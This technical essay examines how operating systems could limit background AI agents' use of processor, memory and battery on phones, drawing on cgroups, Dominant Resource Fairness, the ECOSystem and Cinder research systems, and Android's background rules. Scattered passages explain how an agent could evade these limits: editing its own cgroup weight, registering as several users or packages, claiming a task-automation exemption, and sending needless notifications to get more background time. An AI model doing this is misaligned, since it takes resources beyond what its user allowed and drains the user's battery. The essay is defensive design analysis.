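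Tasks that sleep complicate the accounting, and agents sleep often, for instance while they wait for a language model in a data centre to reply. If sleep erased a negative lag at once, a task could use more than its share, sleep briefly and return without a penalty. Linux therefore keeps the sleeping task in the queue for a while and lets its lag decay gradually, so a task can't escape a negative lag with a short sleep, though a long one still erases it. The scheduler does not track how much processor time a task has used over the day, so an agent that had run all night and then slept for a few minutes would start the morning with no negative lag.

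A task can also ask for shorter slices, which bring its deadlines forward. It then gets the processor sooner but gets no more of it in total. This helps a video call that needs a little time at regular intervals, and an agent cannot use it to enlarge its share.

### Weights and caps in control groups

Control groups extend shares from single tasks to sets of processes. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's official description of the feature, gives the rule. The system adds up the weights of all the active groups under the same parent and gives each group the fraction that its weight makes of the sum. Four settings matter most for limiting an agent's use of the processor and memory:

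| Setting | Type | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| cpu.weight | Share | Sets its fraction of contested processor time. Values run from 1 to 10,000, and the default is 100 |
| cpu.max | Cap | Stops its processes once they have used a set amount of processor time in the current period |
| memory.high | Soft limit | Slows its processes down and takes memory back from them |
| memory.max | Cap | Refuses more memory and, if the group cannot free enough, kills a process in it |

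Suppose the user's app is in a group with a weight of 100 and the agent is in one with a weight of 10. When both are busy, the app gets 100/110 of the processor, or 90.9%, and the agent gets 10/110, or 9.1%. If a backup program with a weight of 100 starts as well, the agent's share falls to 10/210, or 4.8%. When the other two are idle, the agent gets the whole processor because their weights are no longer counted.

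These percentages apply only when programs compete for processor time. On a phone with eight processor cores, an app with two busy threads leaves six cores free, and an agent with six busy threads can fill them all regardless of its weight. This does not take processor time from the app, but it uses energy and heats up the phone while the user is holding it.

Users may sometimes want to give the agent a higher weight. *A Proportional Share Resource Allocation Algorithm*, a related paper on real-time systems, gives the example of a user who would accept a worse picture in a videoconference so that a search through a large mail database finishes sooner. If an agent is doing the search, the user could raise its weight for ten minutes and then lower it again.

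The cap on processor time, cpu.max, consists of two numbers in microseconds. A setting of 20,000 and 100,000 allows the group 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, which is a fifth of one core. Once the group has used its 20 milliseconds, its processes wait for the next period, even if the processor is idle.

### Why a share does not save energy

If an agent gets stuck in a loop from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. on a single-core phone that nobody is using, it gets the whole processor for eight hours whether its weight is 10 or 1, because no other program is competing. By Apple's rough ratios, a device with a fully busy processor draws a hundred times as much power as a sleeping one, and lowering the agent's weight would not reduce that draw.

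This is because the scheduler is work-conserving, a property that Stoica and Abdel-Wahab proved for their algorithm. Giving weight to a dummy program that only holds the processor idle would turn the share into a cap.

Capping processor time at 20% reduces the power draw. If power rises evenly between Apple's figures for 10% use and full use, the phone in the example would draw about 29 times as much power as a sleeping one, instead of 100 times. That is still a lot for a loop that achieves nothing, because the phone stays awake all night.

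The same cap can increase the energy used by a job with a definite end, because the phone stays awake longer. Ten minutes of work at full speed would take fifty minutes at a 20% cap and use almost 40% more energy, if the phone could otherwise have slept for the remaining forty minutes.

The cpu.max setting limits how fast the agent can use processor time, but not how much it uses in a day. Protecting the battery requires a cap on the total over a night or a day, best measured in energy, as in the research systems ECOSystem and Cinder.

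### Why the share must belong to the whole agent

By default, EEVDF aims to give equal time to all runnable tasks of the same priority. If tasks compete one by one, a program can get more time by starting more of them. When the user's app has one busy task and the agent has k, the app gets only 1/(k + 1) of the processor. If each program has its own group, the number of processes makes no difference:

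| Busy processes of the agent | App's part when tasks compete singly | App's part with group weights of 100 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 90.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 90.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 90.9% |

An agent can cause this unintentionally. Many compilers and test suites can start one worker per core, and an agent that needs a result soon has good reason to use that option. Lowering the weight of each of the agent's tasks only raises the number of tasks needed to cause the problem. If each has a tenth of the app's weight, ten of them together get as much processor time as the app.

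A control group prevents this because a new process starts in the same group as the process that created it. Ninety-nine helpers would divide the agent's 9.1% among themselves. The groups form a tree, and Heo notes that settings lower in the tree cannot override limits set higher up. An agent could therefore put its tasks in subgroups and give the urgent ones more weight without changing its total share. Currencies protect other programs in the same way.

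A new process joins the control group of the process that started it, which may not be the program that requested it. If an agent asks the system's job scheduler to run a script at three in the morning, the script runs in the job scheduler's group, and the agent's weight has no effect on it. A ticket transfer would make the script draw on the agent's share, but control groups have no equivalent. The operating system would have to record which program requested the job and place the script in the agent's group when it starts.

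The limit also depends on file permissions. Linux lets an administrator give an ordinary user control of part of the tree, and that user can then create subgroups and move processes among them. To move a process from one group to another, the user needs write access to the nearest group that contains both. In Heo's example, a user controls two branches but cannot move a process between them, because the group above both belongs to someone else.

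An agent that runs under its user's own account can change any control group that the user can. If the user controls a branch that contains both the app and the agent, the agent could raise its own weight or move its helpers into the app's group with an ordinary shell command. Shapira and colleagues' agents could run any command on their machines, so a limit of this kind would have held only as long as none of them tried to change it. A separate account for the agent, without write access to the group that contains both programs, would close this gap.

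### Limits on memory

Memory is harder to divide by shares than processor time. A scheduler can take the processor away from a program within milliseconds and give it back later with nothing lost. Memory holds data that the program may need again, so before the system can reuse that memory, it has to compress the data, write it to storage or, if the data can be reloaded, discard it.

Waldspurger proposed that when a system runs short of memory, it should take a unit from the program with the fewest tickets per unit held. Suppose an app with 900 tickets holds 3 GB and an agent with 100 tickets holds 1 GB. The app has 300 tickets per gigabyte and the agent has 100, so the agent loses memory first. If the app needs more, the agent keeps losing memory to it until the app holds 3.6 GB and the agent 0.4 GB, at which point both have 250 tickets per gigabyte. The agent can therefore use spare memory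 until another program needs it, as it can with spare processor time.

Linux control groups have no such weight for memory and rely mainly on limits. With memory.high at 2 GB and memory.max at 3 GB, an agent could run a test suite that needs 1.5 GB without interference. If the suite grew to 2.5 GB, the system would slow it down and try to reclaim memory. If it reached 3 GB and the system could not reclaim enough, the system would kill a process in the agent's group. Without a limit, the agent could use up all the device's memory, and the system might then kill the program with the user's unsaved document.

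Both limits apply even when the device has plenty of free memory, and both can waste energy. If the system kills a nearly finished test run, its work is lost, and the agent receives an error and may start the run again. At memory.high, the tool slows down but the agent receives no message, so it cannot tell whether the limit or the tool is the cause. Some controllers built for agents set limits for each tool call and send the agent the reason when a call fails.

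When a process moves to another group, the memory it already holds still counts against the old group. Moving is also slow, so Heo advises against moving processes often. An agent's tools should therefore start in the right group.

### Dividing several resources at once

An agent usually needs both processor time and memory, and programs need them in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to divide several resources at once.

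Ghodsi and colleagues start from max-min fairness, the usual rule for sharing a single resource. Each user gets an equal share, and whatever one user does not want goes to the others. In an example from their slides, three users share a processor and the first wants no more than 20% of it, so the other two get 40% each. With weights of 1 and 2, two users would get one third and two thirds.

Applying the rule to several resources requires a single number for each user. Ghodsi and colleagues use the user's share of what they call the dominant resource, the one where that user needs the largest fraction of the total. They then make these shares as equal as possible across users.

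In the standard example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of the second user's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. The first user could be an agent that runs a local model, and the second a person exporting video. Each of the agent's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each export task takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is the processors.

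The rule gives the agent three tasks and the export two. The agent then holds 12 of the 18 GB of memory and the export holds 6 of the 9 processors, which is two thirds in each case. All the processors are busy and 4 GB of memory remain free. If each had received half the machine instead, the agent could have run 2.25 tasks and the export 1.5, so both do better under the rule. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user would ever do better with an equal slice of every resource.

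They also proved that the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that a user cannot get a better allocation by lying about what its tasks need. This is useful for agents because the operating system often has no better source of information about an agent's needs than the agent itself. The table shows what happens in the example when the agent lies. As in the proof, programs can run fractions of tasks.

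| What the agent tells the system | Tasks the agent can run | Tasks the export can run |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 1 processor and 4 GB per task | 3 | 2 |
| Too much memory: 1 processor and 6 GB | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Too many processors: 3 processors and 4 GB | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The true needs, but registered as two separate agents | 4.15 | 1.38 |

The agent gains nothing by exaggerating in either of the two middle rows. Strategy-proofness removes the reward for a false claim, but the claim can still hurt other programs. In the third row, it halves the agent's own output and reduces the user's by a quarter, because the system sets aside processors that the agent doesn't use. A language model could cause this loss unintentionally by misjudging what a test suite needs.

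The last row is another version of the problem in which a program gets a larger share by starting more processes. The proof covers lies about needs but not about identity, so an agent that can register a helper as a separate user still gets more than its share, at the expense of the user's own program. The operating system, not the agent, therefore has to decide what counts as one agent.

The proof also assumes that each user's tasks need resources in fixed proportions and that each user always benefits from running more of them. An agent's proportions change from one step to the next, since loading a model mainly takes memory and compiling a program mainly takes processor time. The rule also allocates resources regardless of whether the tasks are worth running, so an agent that keeps repeating a failed repair can state its needs truthfully and receive its full share.

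Equal shares would give most background agents too much, but assigning them lower weights can correct that. Adding the battery to the list of resources would not protect it, because this rule, like a share of the processor, does not account for what the user will need later.

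## Energy as a budget: ECOSystem and Cinder

The research systems ECOSystem and Cinder capped energy instead of processor time. Both gave each program an energy allowance and stopped running the program when the allowance ran out.

### ECOSystem's allowances

In *ECOSystem*, Zeng, Ellis and colleagues (2002) modified Linux on an IBM laptop to ration programs' energy in units of "currentcy", a blend of "current" and "currency". Each unit lets a program use 0.01 millijoules within a limited time. The program's use of the processor, the disk and the wireless card all draws on the same allowance.

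The user chooses how long the battery should last and what share of the energy each task gets. In one test, the battery held 38.9 watt-hours and the target was 2.16 hours, which allowed an average draw of 18 watts. The screen, the idle hardware and everything else that ECOSystem did not manage drew a constant 13 watts. That left 5 watts for the tasks, or 5 joules every second.

At the start of each second, the system divides these 5 joules according to the shares. With a 70:30 split, the first task gets 3.5 joules and the second gets 1.5. The processor drew 15.55 watts when busy, so 3.5 joules can run it for about 225 milliseconds. A task that has used up its allowance waits for the next second. If every task has run out, the system halts the processor even though programs are waiting. A task can save up to ten seconds' worth of unused energy, and the system discards the rest.

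ECOSystem combines shares with a cap and is deliberately not work-conserving, so an agent stuck in a loop overnight could use only its allowance, even if no other program were running.

### Results on the laptop

Zeng and colleagues ran an image-compression program and the Netscape browser together on the 5-watt budget:

| Energy split, images to browser | Processor time for images | Average time to load a page |
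|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 22.6% | 29.2 seconds |
| 50:50 | 16.1% | 9.9 seconds |
| 30:70 | 9.7% | 3.9 seconds |
| 20:80 | 6.5% | 3.0 seconds |

The image program's processor time fell in proportion to its energy, but the browser's delays did not shrink in proportion to its allowance. Raising that allowance from 1.5 to 2.5 watts cut the delay by 19 seconds a page, while going from 3.5 to 4 watts cut it by less than one second. If the image program were a background agent, the first cuts to its budget would speed up the user's browsing a lot, and the last cuts would barely help.

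At the 20:80 split, the browser used 3.66 of its 4 watts. The image program could have used the remainder but stayed at 1 watt. *Currentcy*, a 2003 follow-up by Zeng, Ellis and colleagues, extended the system to leave less energy unspent at the end of the target period and to track what each program needed.

On the laptop, the budget controlled only 5 of the 18 watts. Even if ECOSystem had stopped every task, the 13 watts of constant draw would have emptied the battery in three hours. Zeng and colleagues also emulated a handheld device with a constant draw of 0.02 watts, where tightening the budget extended battery life from 9 hours to 25. A music player received the 80 milliwatts it needed throughout and never skipped, while the browser's loading time rose from 3 seconds to 31.

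### Cinder's reserves and taps

App stores soon filled phones with programs from thousands of developers. *Apprehending Joule Thieves with Cinder* (Rumble, Stutsman and colleagues, 2009) argued that this made rationing energy more urgent. *Energy Management in Mobile Devices with the Cinder Operating System* (Roy, Rumble and colleagues, 2011) then tested rationing on an HTC Dream, an early Android phone.

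In ECOSystem, a program shared one energy allowance with everything it started, so a browser could not limit how much energy its plugins used. Cinder lets programs subdivide their energy. A reserve holds an amount of energy that a program may use, and a tap moves energy from one reserve to another at a set rate. The battery is the first reserve, and all the others draw from it directly or through other reserves. A program can run only while it has energy in at least one reserve.

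For example, a tap of 750 milliwatts from a 15,000-joule battery would let a browser run for about 5.6 hours. The browser can then attach a smaller tap to a plugin's reserve and limit the plugin to a tenth of the browser's energy. An agent could do the same for each helper it starts. However, the 5.6 hours don't account for the test phone's idle draw, which was 699 milliwatts because Cinder did not use the phone's low-power states. Together with the browser, that would empty the battery in under three hours.

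To test isolation, Roy and colleagues gave two programs 68 milliwatts each, half of what the busy processor needed. The second program then started two child programs and gave each a quarter of its energy. The first program still received about half the processor time.

In another test, two background programs shared 14 milliwatts, enough for 10% of the processor's time. When one moved to the foreground, Cinder opened a second tap that let the program use the processor fully, then closed the tap when the program returned to the background.

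Programs can also read their own reserves. On a laptop running Cinder, an image viewer requested lower-quality pictures when its reserve ran low. With the same energy supply, it finished in less than a fifth of the time taken by a version without this feature. An agent could similarly switch to a smaller model or put off a task.

### Hoarding

A program that uses less than its tap supplies could save up energy for hours and then drain the battery all at once. To prevent this, Cinder returns the energy in each reserve to the battery with a half-life of 10 minutes. An unused reserve stops growing at about 14.4 minutes' worth of supply (the tap's rate multiplied by 600 seconds/ln 2), when it loses energy as fast as the tap refills it.

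This limit is too loose to prevent short bursts. When Roy and colleagues raised the foreground tap to 300 milliwatts, more than twice what the processor could use, the first program accumulated the surplus during its ten seconds in the foreground. It kept running fast after returning to the background, and when the second program came to the foreground, the first used half the processor until that surplus ran out. An agent that the user watches for a minute could do the same, so the foreground tap should supply no more than the program can use.

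### Pooling energy for the radio

On the HTC Dream, sending a single byte could use 9.5 joules, because the radio powered up and then stayed on for 20 seconds. When small background programs check for messages at different times, each one uses this energy separately.

Cinder's network service makes programs share the energy needed to start the radio. If a program tries to send data while the radio is off, the service makes it wait and collects energy from its tap, and from those of other waiting programs, in a common reserve. When the reserve holds 125% of the average energy needed to start the radio, the radio turns on and all the waiting programs proceed. The common reserve is exempt from the ten-minute decay, since it could otherwise lose the energy it is saving.

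Roy and colleagues tested this with a mail checker and a news reader that each tried to connect once a minute, 15 seconds apart. Each received enough energy to start the radio only once every two minutes, but together they could afford it every minute. They compared this with an ordinary network service that had no energy limits:

| Over 20 minutes | Without pooling | With pooling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
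| Time with the radio active | 949 seconds | 510 seconds | 46% |
| Energy used while it was active | 1,064 joules | 594 joules | 44% |
| Total energy used by the phone | 1,238 joules | 1,083 joules | 12.5% |

The total fell by much less because the phone draws a lot of power even when idle. The saving also came from running the two programs' requests together, which a system could do without giving either program an energy budget.

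Once the radio is on, Cinder deducts energy from a program's budget for the extra time that each message keeps it on. A message sent one second after the previous one adds one second of radio time, while a message sent 15 seconds after it adds 15. An agent therefore uses the least of its budget, and of the battery, when it checks for mail just after another program has used the network.

### What 5% of a battery buys

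A 15-watt-hour battery holds 54,000 joules. This is a realistic size for a phone. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) lists about 12.7 watt-hours for an iPhone 14 and about 17.8 for a Pixel 8. If the user gives an agent 5% of the battery for a 16-hour day, the agent has 2,700 joules. A tap of about 47 milliwatts would supply that energy evenly over the 57,600 seconds.

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?*, measured how much energy small language models use on a Pixel 8 Pro. The table applies the agent's budget to their results for short yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would be right about half the time:

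| Model | Energy per answer | Answers a day from 2,700 joules | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 47 joules | 57 | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 76 joules | 35 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99 joules | 27 | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 197 joules | 13 | 88% |

The figures cover the whole phone, including the dimmed screen, so they somewhat overstate what the model alone adds. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a phone can process about 500 prompts on a full charge. With a 15-watt-hour battery, that is about 108 joules per prompt, which is close to the figure for Gemma.

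A smaller model does not always use less energy. Qwen-2.5-1.5B used twice as much as the larger Gemma-2-2B, mostly because it took 48 seconds to process a question of about 60 tokens. Longer answers also use more energy. Gemma's answers of about 540 tokens took 405 joules each, so the budget would cover six a day.

An agent that woke every half hour for 16 hours would need 32 short answers from Gemma. Those would use about 3,160 joules, which is already over budget. Its prompts would probably also be much longer than these questions. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Gemma used about 0.23 joules to read each additional token in the question. If that rate held for a 2,000-token prompt, the shortest that OpenClaw's documentation gives for a scheduled run, one run would use about 550 joules and the budget would cover fewer than five runs a day.

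How the system releases the budget also matters. With Cinder's ten-minute half-life, a reserve fed by a 47-milliwatt tap could never hold more than about 41 joules, less than half the energy needed for a short answer from Gemma. The model would run for about seven seconds, use up the reserve and take another 20 minutes to finish. ECOSystem would let it save less than half a joule. Both systems suit programs that can work in small steps, but a model call is more like starting the radio, where part of the required energy achieves nothing useful. A system for agents could follow Cinder's network service and start the call only once the agent had saved enough energy for all of it, which would take about 35 minutes at this rate.

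### Charging the program that made the request

An agent's budget does little to limit it if the system charges its work to other programs. ECOSystem and Cinder both build on *Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999), which addressed this problem for servers. Operating systems traditionally used the process both to decide what a program may access and to decide where to charge the resources it uses. But a process doesn't always correspond to one activity, since one server process may work for many customers and one customer's request may involve several processes. A resource container is an account for an activity, separate from the processes that carry it out. If an assistant asks the phone's download service for an attachment, the service can keep its own access rights while the system charges the work to the assistant's container.

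ECOSystem attaches the account to the work itself. When a program writes a file, the system labels the data with the program's container and charges that container when the data reaches the disk, even if a system process does the writing later. Zeng and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that charges all energy to whichever program is using the processor at the time. They ran three test programs together for about nine minutes:

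| Program | Charge under ECOSystem | Charge under the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to the disk | 340 joules | 0.5 joules |
| Receives data over the network | 810 joules | 286 joules |
| Computes continuously | 8,237 joules | 9,095 joules |

The simpler method charged the disk program almost nothing, because that program rarely used the processor.

Some energy is used on behalf of several programs. ECOSystem divides the energy for starting the disk among the programs that used it, according to how much data each read or wrote. If several programs change the same piece of data before the system saves it, ECOSystem attributes all the energy for the write to the last one. Zeng and colleagues expected such errors to even out over time.

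Cinder avoids much of this bookkeeping. It extends HiStar, a research operating system in which a program that needs a service runs the service's code on its own thread, so the energy comes out of the program's reserve. On Linux, programs usually send the service a message instead, and the service may not know which program sent it. A program could include its name in the message, but the service couldn't trust that the name was true. Roy and colleagues concluded that a robust solution would require changing how the Linux kernel passes messages.

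Both systems deduct the energy used to receive network data from the receiving program's budget, so a stranger could use up an agent's budget by sending it large emails.

### How accurate the meters are

Most phones cannot measure how much energy each component uses. Zou and colleagues note that commercial devices still lack the sensors to do this, so they had to predict the power used by the phone's AI accelerator and memory. ECOSystem and Cinder also predicted energy use. Their developers measured beforehand how much power each component used in each state, and the systems multiplied each figure by the time spent in that state.

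The predictions can be wrong because power varies within a state. On the HTC Dream, the processor drew 13% more power for memory-heavy instructions than for simple arithmetic. Cinder could not distinguish the two, so it always deducted energy at the higher rate. Power is especially hard to predict during long model runs. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* that estimates based on processor speed drift as the phone heats up, because the phone changes speed to protect itself and a hot chip leaks more current.

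Ehsani and colleagues instead read the battery's current and voltage ten times a second on a Galaxy S25 Ultra and subtracted the phone's idle power. This captures the total, but can't separate an agent's share from that of a video call running at the same time. The totals can also be unstable. Guégain and Coignion measured each model 18 times on a phone, and for some, the 95% confidence interval for the average energy per token was wider than the average. If the average were 100 joules, for example, the interval could run from 49 to 151. On a server, the interval was always narrower than 5% of the average.

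Battery readings can still compensate for a wrong power estimate. Zeng and colleagues deliberately set ECOSystem's estimate of processor power to 14 watts instead of the actual 15.55, and the battery fell about 10% short of its target life. When the system checked the battery every 30 seconds and adjusted the total energy allowance, it met the target. This adjustment doesn't correct the estimates for individual programs, so a program whose energy use is underestimated still gets more than its share.

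The correction also needs fine-grained battery readings, but the HTC Dream reported its battery level only in whole percentages. On a 15-watt-hour battery, one percentage point is 540 joules, a fifth of the agent's daily budget.

### Why phones did not adopt energy budgets

A closed second processor controlled the HTC Dream's radio and battery sensors, and its maker published no documentation for them. Roy and colleagues needed about 12,000 lines of code and a closed Android library to get the radio working. Phone calls connected but were silent because the team had not yet adapted the audio software. The team also built a version of Cinder on Linux, which supported far more hardware but could not reliably identify which program had requested a service.

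Compatibility was another obstacle. Computerwoche reported in *Stanford's Cinder OS tightens mobile power control* that Philip Levis, one of Cinder's developers, said the team was not building in compatibility with established platforms. He thought they could add it later. The budgets were also hard to set because the industry knew too little about how third-party apps behaved, according to *Resource reservation and power management in Android*, a 2011 master's thesis.

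These obstacles explain why a university system did not become a product, but not why Google and Apple, which control their own software and have far more access to the hardware, did not build something similar. The following reasons are inferences.

Someone has to choose the size of each app's energy budget. Few users know whether a mail app needs 5 milliwatts or 50, and its developer has an interest in asking for more. Too small a budget would delay messages. If the meters are inaccurate, the system might also stop an app for energy that another app used. It is easier to limit when and how often apps may run in the background, because the system can count wake-ups exactly.

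The benefit of a background energy budget may also have seemed small. Much of a phone's energy goes to the screen and other uses that such a budget cannot reduce, and grouping network requests saves radio energy without a budget.

The idea has continued in data centres, where operators pay for the electricity. *Ecovisor* (Souza, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) gave each cloud application its own virtual energy supply. Qiao, Fang and Cidon (2024) showed that Linux could account for energy without kernel changes.

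The case for energy budgets on phones is stronger for agents than it was for mail apps. A single answer from a local model can use ten times as much energy as starting the HTC Dream's radio, so even a meter that is off by 20% would detect an agent that ran the model all night. A user can also limit an agent to 5% of the battery without knowing how many milliwatts it needs. But a phone's energy budget does not limit the resources the agent uses when it runs a model in a data centre.

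## Android's limits on background work, 2008 to 2026

Android limits how long and how often apps run in the background, but not how much energy they use. Google has tightened these limits in most years since 2015, often by restricting something apps had started relying on because of an earlier rule. Each rule has exemptions, and a background agent could use several of them.

### Wake locks on request

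The HTC Dream, on which Roy and colleagues tested Cinder, was the first phone sold with Android, in 2008. When the screen turned off, the processor went to sleep, which would have interrupted music or a long download. Android therefore let apps take partial wake locks. It set no quota for these locks, and the processor could not sleep until every app had released its locks.

In *Optimize your app battery using Android vitals wake lock metric*, Yuan (2025) describes how an error can end an app's task before the app reaches the line of code that releases its wake lock. Yuan advises developers to release the lock in a block that runs even after an error, and to set a timeout, such as ten minutes. Both precautions are optional, and an app without them can keep a phone awake for hours while doing nothing.

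### Doze and App Standby (2015)

Android 6 introduced Doze, which overrides wake locks when nobody is using the phone. Google and the Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's source code, describe how it works:

1. The phone is unplugged and lying still with its screen off. After a while, the system puts it into Doze.
2. The system cuts off apps' network access and ignores their wake locks. It also postpones ordinary alarms, data syncs and jobs, which are tasks that apps have handed to Android's scheduler.
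3. After a period of sleep, the system opens a short maintenance window. It restores network access and runs all the postponed work together.
4. The phone goes back to sleep for longer than before. The gaps between windows keep growing, up to a maximum of a few hours.
5. Doze ends when someone moves the phone, turns on the screen or plugs in a charger, or shortly before an alarm clock is due to ring.

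Suppose four apps each check for messages every half hour, all at different minutes. Without Doze, the phone wakes eight times an hour, or 56 times in seven hours. With Doze, if maintenance windows opened after one, three and seven hours, the phone would wake three times and each app would check three times instead of fourteen. This saves energy because the apps do less work and share the remaining wake-ups. Cinder's network service also made apps share the radio, but Doze does this without measuring any app's energy use.

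The first version of Doze did not take effect while the phone was moving. Android 7 added a lighter form in 2016 that starts whenever the screen is off and the phone is unplugged. It cuts off network access and postpones jobs and syncs until the next maintenance window, but it does not override wake locks or postpone alarms.

Android 6 also introduced App Standby, which applies to individual apps the user has not used for some time. If the phone is idle for long periods, such an app gets network access about once a day. Opening the app or plugging in the phone lifts the restriction.

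Several exemptions from Doze matter for agents:

- **Urgent messages.** An app's server can send a high-priority message through Google's messaging service. The phone then gives the app brief network access and lets it hold a wake lock. An agent's server could watch the user's mailbox and wake the phone only for something important, which would use far less energy than half-hourly checks. Google wants developers to reserve these messages for notifications. Since Android 13, the system has downgraded them for apps that repeatedly send them without showing one, according to Google.
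- **Special alarms.** Apps can set "while-idle" alarms that go off during Doze. Google's documentation is inconsistent on how many. One page gives a limit of seven an hour, and the Android Open Source Project gives one every 15 minutes per app. Microsoft's *Understanding Android's Doze Functionality* gave an early limit of one every nine minutes. An agent that wakes every half hour stays within all three.
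- **Permission from the user.** A user can exempt an app, which may then use the network and hold partial wake locks during Doze. Google lets only certain kinds of app ask for this directly. One is the task automation app, whose core function is scheduling automated actions, and many agents could plausibly claim to be one.
- **Preinstalled software.** According to the Android Open Source Project's *Power management*, preloaded system apps are typically exempt from the start, and users cannot remove an exemption that is built into the system. An assistant that came with the phone could therefore keep running when a rival from the app store could not.

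### Limits on background services (2017)

Doze did nothing while someone was using the phone. An app could start a service, a part of the app that runs without a screen, and leave it running while the user did something else. Many services running at once took up memory and slowed the foreground app.

Since Android 8, the system has stopped an app's background services a few minutes after the user leaves the app. To continue, the app has to hand its work to the scheduler or run a foreground service, which must show the user a notification. According to Android Authority, the rule was meant to stop apps from using too many resources. By default, it applied only to apps built for Android 8, but users could turn it on for others.

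A foreground service suits an agent fairly well. The user can see from its notification that the agent is working, and the agent can keep running after the user switches to another app. But developers can also use foreground services to avoid the background limits, and later versions of Android restricted these services too.

### Standby buckets (2018)

Android 9 replaced the single standby state with buckets, which give frequently used apps more background time than rarely used ones. The system sorts apps by how recently and how often the user opens them. Some phones instead use a machine-learning model to predict when an app will next be used, so they can put an app the user has just closed in a bucket with little background time.

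Tate, in *The job scheduler now backs off jobs based on standby bucketing*, a change to Android's source code, set the first limits. Apps in the "working set" bucket could run jobs about once an hour, "frequent" apps about every six hours and "rare" apps about once a day. Android now limits the total running time instead, which also stops an app from making up for fewer jobs with longer ones. Google currently gives these approximate figures:

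| Bucket | Which apps | Time for ordinary jobs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | In use now or very recently | 20 minutes in any hour | No limit |
| Working set | In regular use | 10 minutes in any 4 hours | 10 an hour |
| Frequent | Used often, but not daily | 10 minutes in any 12 hours | 2 an hour |
| Rare | Seldom used | 10 minutes in any 24 hours | 1 an hour |
| Restricted | Unused, or heavy users of resources | One session a day of up to 10 minutes | 1 a day |

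Apps in the two lowest buckets also lose background network access. Each app has a separate daily allowance for expedited jobs, which start promptly. The allowance ranges from 30 minutes in the active bucket to 5 minutes in the restricted one. While the phone is charging, the job limits apply only to the restricted bucket.

Because these limits are quotas, they can protect energy that the user will need later. But Android sorts apps into buckets by treating the user's attention as a measure of an app's value. This works for a game or a shopping app, but a background agent is useful because the user doesn't have to open it. According to Google, since Android 13 an app goes into the restricted bucket after eight days without any interaction, unless an exemption applies. An agent that sorted mail for eight days without any interaction from the user could then run only once a day.

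The ways apps can leave or avoid the restricted bucket could encourage bad design. Tapping an app's notification temporarily moves the app into the active bucket, so an agent's developer has a reason to send notifications the user doesn't need. Apps with an active widget on the home screen are exempt from the restricted bucket, as are apps the user has set to "unrestricted". Google advises developers not to manipulate which bucket their apps are placed in.

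Quotas also depend on what the system counts as one app. Google notes that if a developer splits an app into several packages, those packages can be placed in different buckets with different levels of access. An agent split into two packages might therefore get two allowances, much as an agent that registers twice gets more resources under dominant resource fairness.

Android 9 also began checking apps directly for misbehaviour. The Android Open Source Project lists 26 kinds of anomaly that phone makers can check for, including long wake locks, frequent wake-ups and excessive location scans. When the system detects one, it can suggest that the user restrict the app. A restricted app cannot run jobs, set off alarms or use the network in the background, but it works normally when the user opens it. The user normally makes this decision, but may not know whether an assistant's heavy use of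 resources was worthwhile.

### Permission for exact alarms (2021)

Once jobs were subject to quotas, alarms became a more attractive way to start background work on time. An exact alarm wakes the phone at a set time, so the system cannot delay the alarm and group it with other work. Android 12 required apps to have a permission to set exact alarms, unless they were exempt from battery restrictions. According to Esper, which makes software for managing Android devices, Android granted this permission automatically at installation, and users could revoke it later.

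The first permission did little to discourage apps that didn't need precise timing, because Android granted it automatically. Android 13 added a second permission, which Esper describes as reserved for alarm, clock and calendar apps. Google Play refuses to publish other apps that request it. Android 14 then stopped granting the first permission by default to most newly installed apps, so those apps have to ask the user for it.

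Few agents would lose much from needing permission to set exact alarms. Checking the mail at 9:04 instead of 9:00 makes little difference, and inexact alarms, including those that work during Doze, don't need that permission. The delay can also let the system combine the agent's wake-up with another app's.

### Foreground services and the job quotas of Android 16

Foreground services remained the easiest way around the background limits. Google restricted them in several steps:

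- Android 12 stopped most apps from starting a foreground service while they were in the background.
- Android 14 required every foreground service to declare a type, such as location tracking, media playback or data transfer, along with a matching permission.
- Android 15 set a time limit of six hours a day for two of these types, data transfer and media processing.

Until Android 16, an app running a foreground service could also run jobs with no time limit. Apps in the active bucket had no limit on jobs either, and a long-running foreground service was enough to put an app in that bucket. Android 16 ended both exemptions in 2025. According to Google, it also began to count jobs toward the limit if they start while the app is on screen and continue after the user leaves.

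Guan's *JobScheduler*, the change to the source code that adjusted the quotas, shows how much they fell:

| Bucket | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from battery restrictions | No limit | 10 minutes in 20 |
| Active | No limit | 10 minutes in 30 |
| Working set | 10 minutes in 2 hours | 10 minutes in 4 hours |
| Frequent | 10 minutes in 8 hours | 10 minutes in 12 hours |

A later change, which appears in the e Foundation's copy of Android's source code, changed the values in the top two rows. The current documentation gives the active bucket 20 minutes in every 60. That is still one third of the time, but a single job can now run twice as long before it reaches the limit.

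Guan also reduced the expedited time that apps earn back when people use them. An app used to earn ten seconds for every 30 seconds on screen, and now earns ten seconds for every five minutes. Ten minutes of use therefore earns 20 seconds instead of 200, so a short visit to an agent's app allows less background work.

The active bucket allows up to eight hours of jobs a day. This limit would stop a loop from running continuously, but a task that achieved nothing could still use much of the battery.

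### Memory and better explanations in Android 17

The main new limit in Android 17 is on memory. Google's *Behavior changes* describes a maximum for each app that depends on the phone's total memory. An app that exceeds it can crash, but Google expects this to affect few apps because the limit targets memory leaks and other extreme cases. Google's list of changes in Android 17 contains no further cut to the job quotas.

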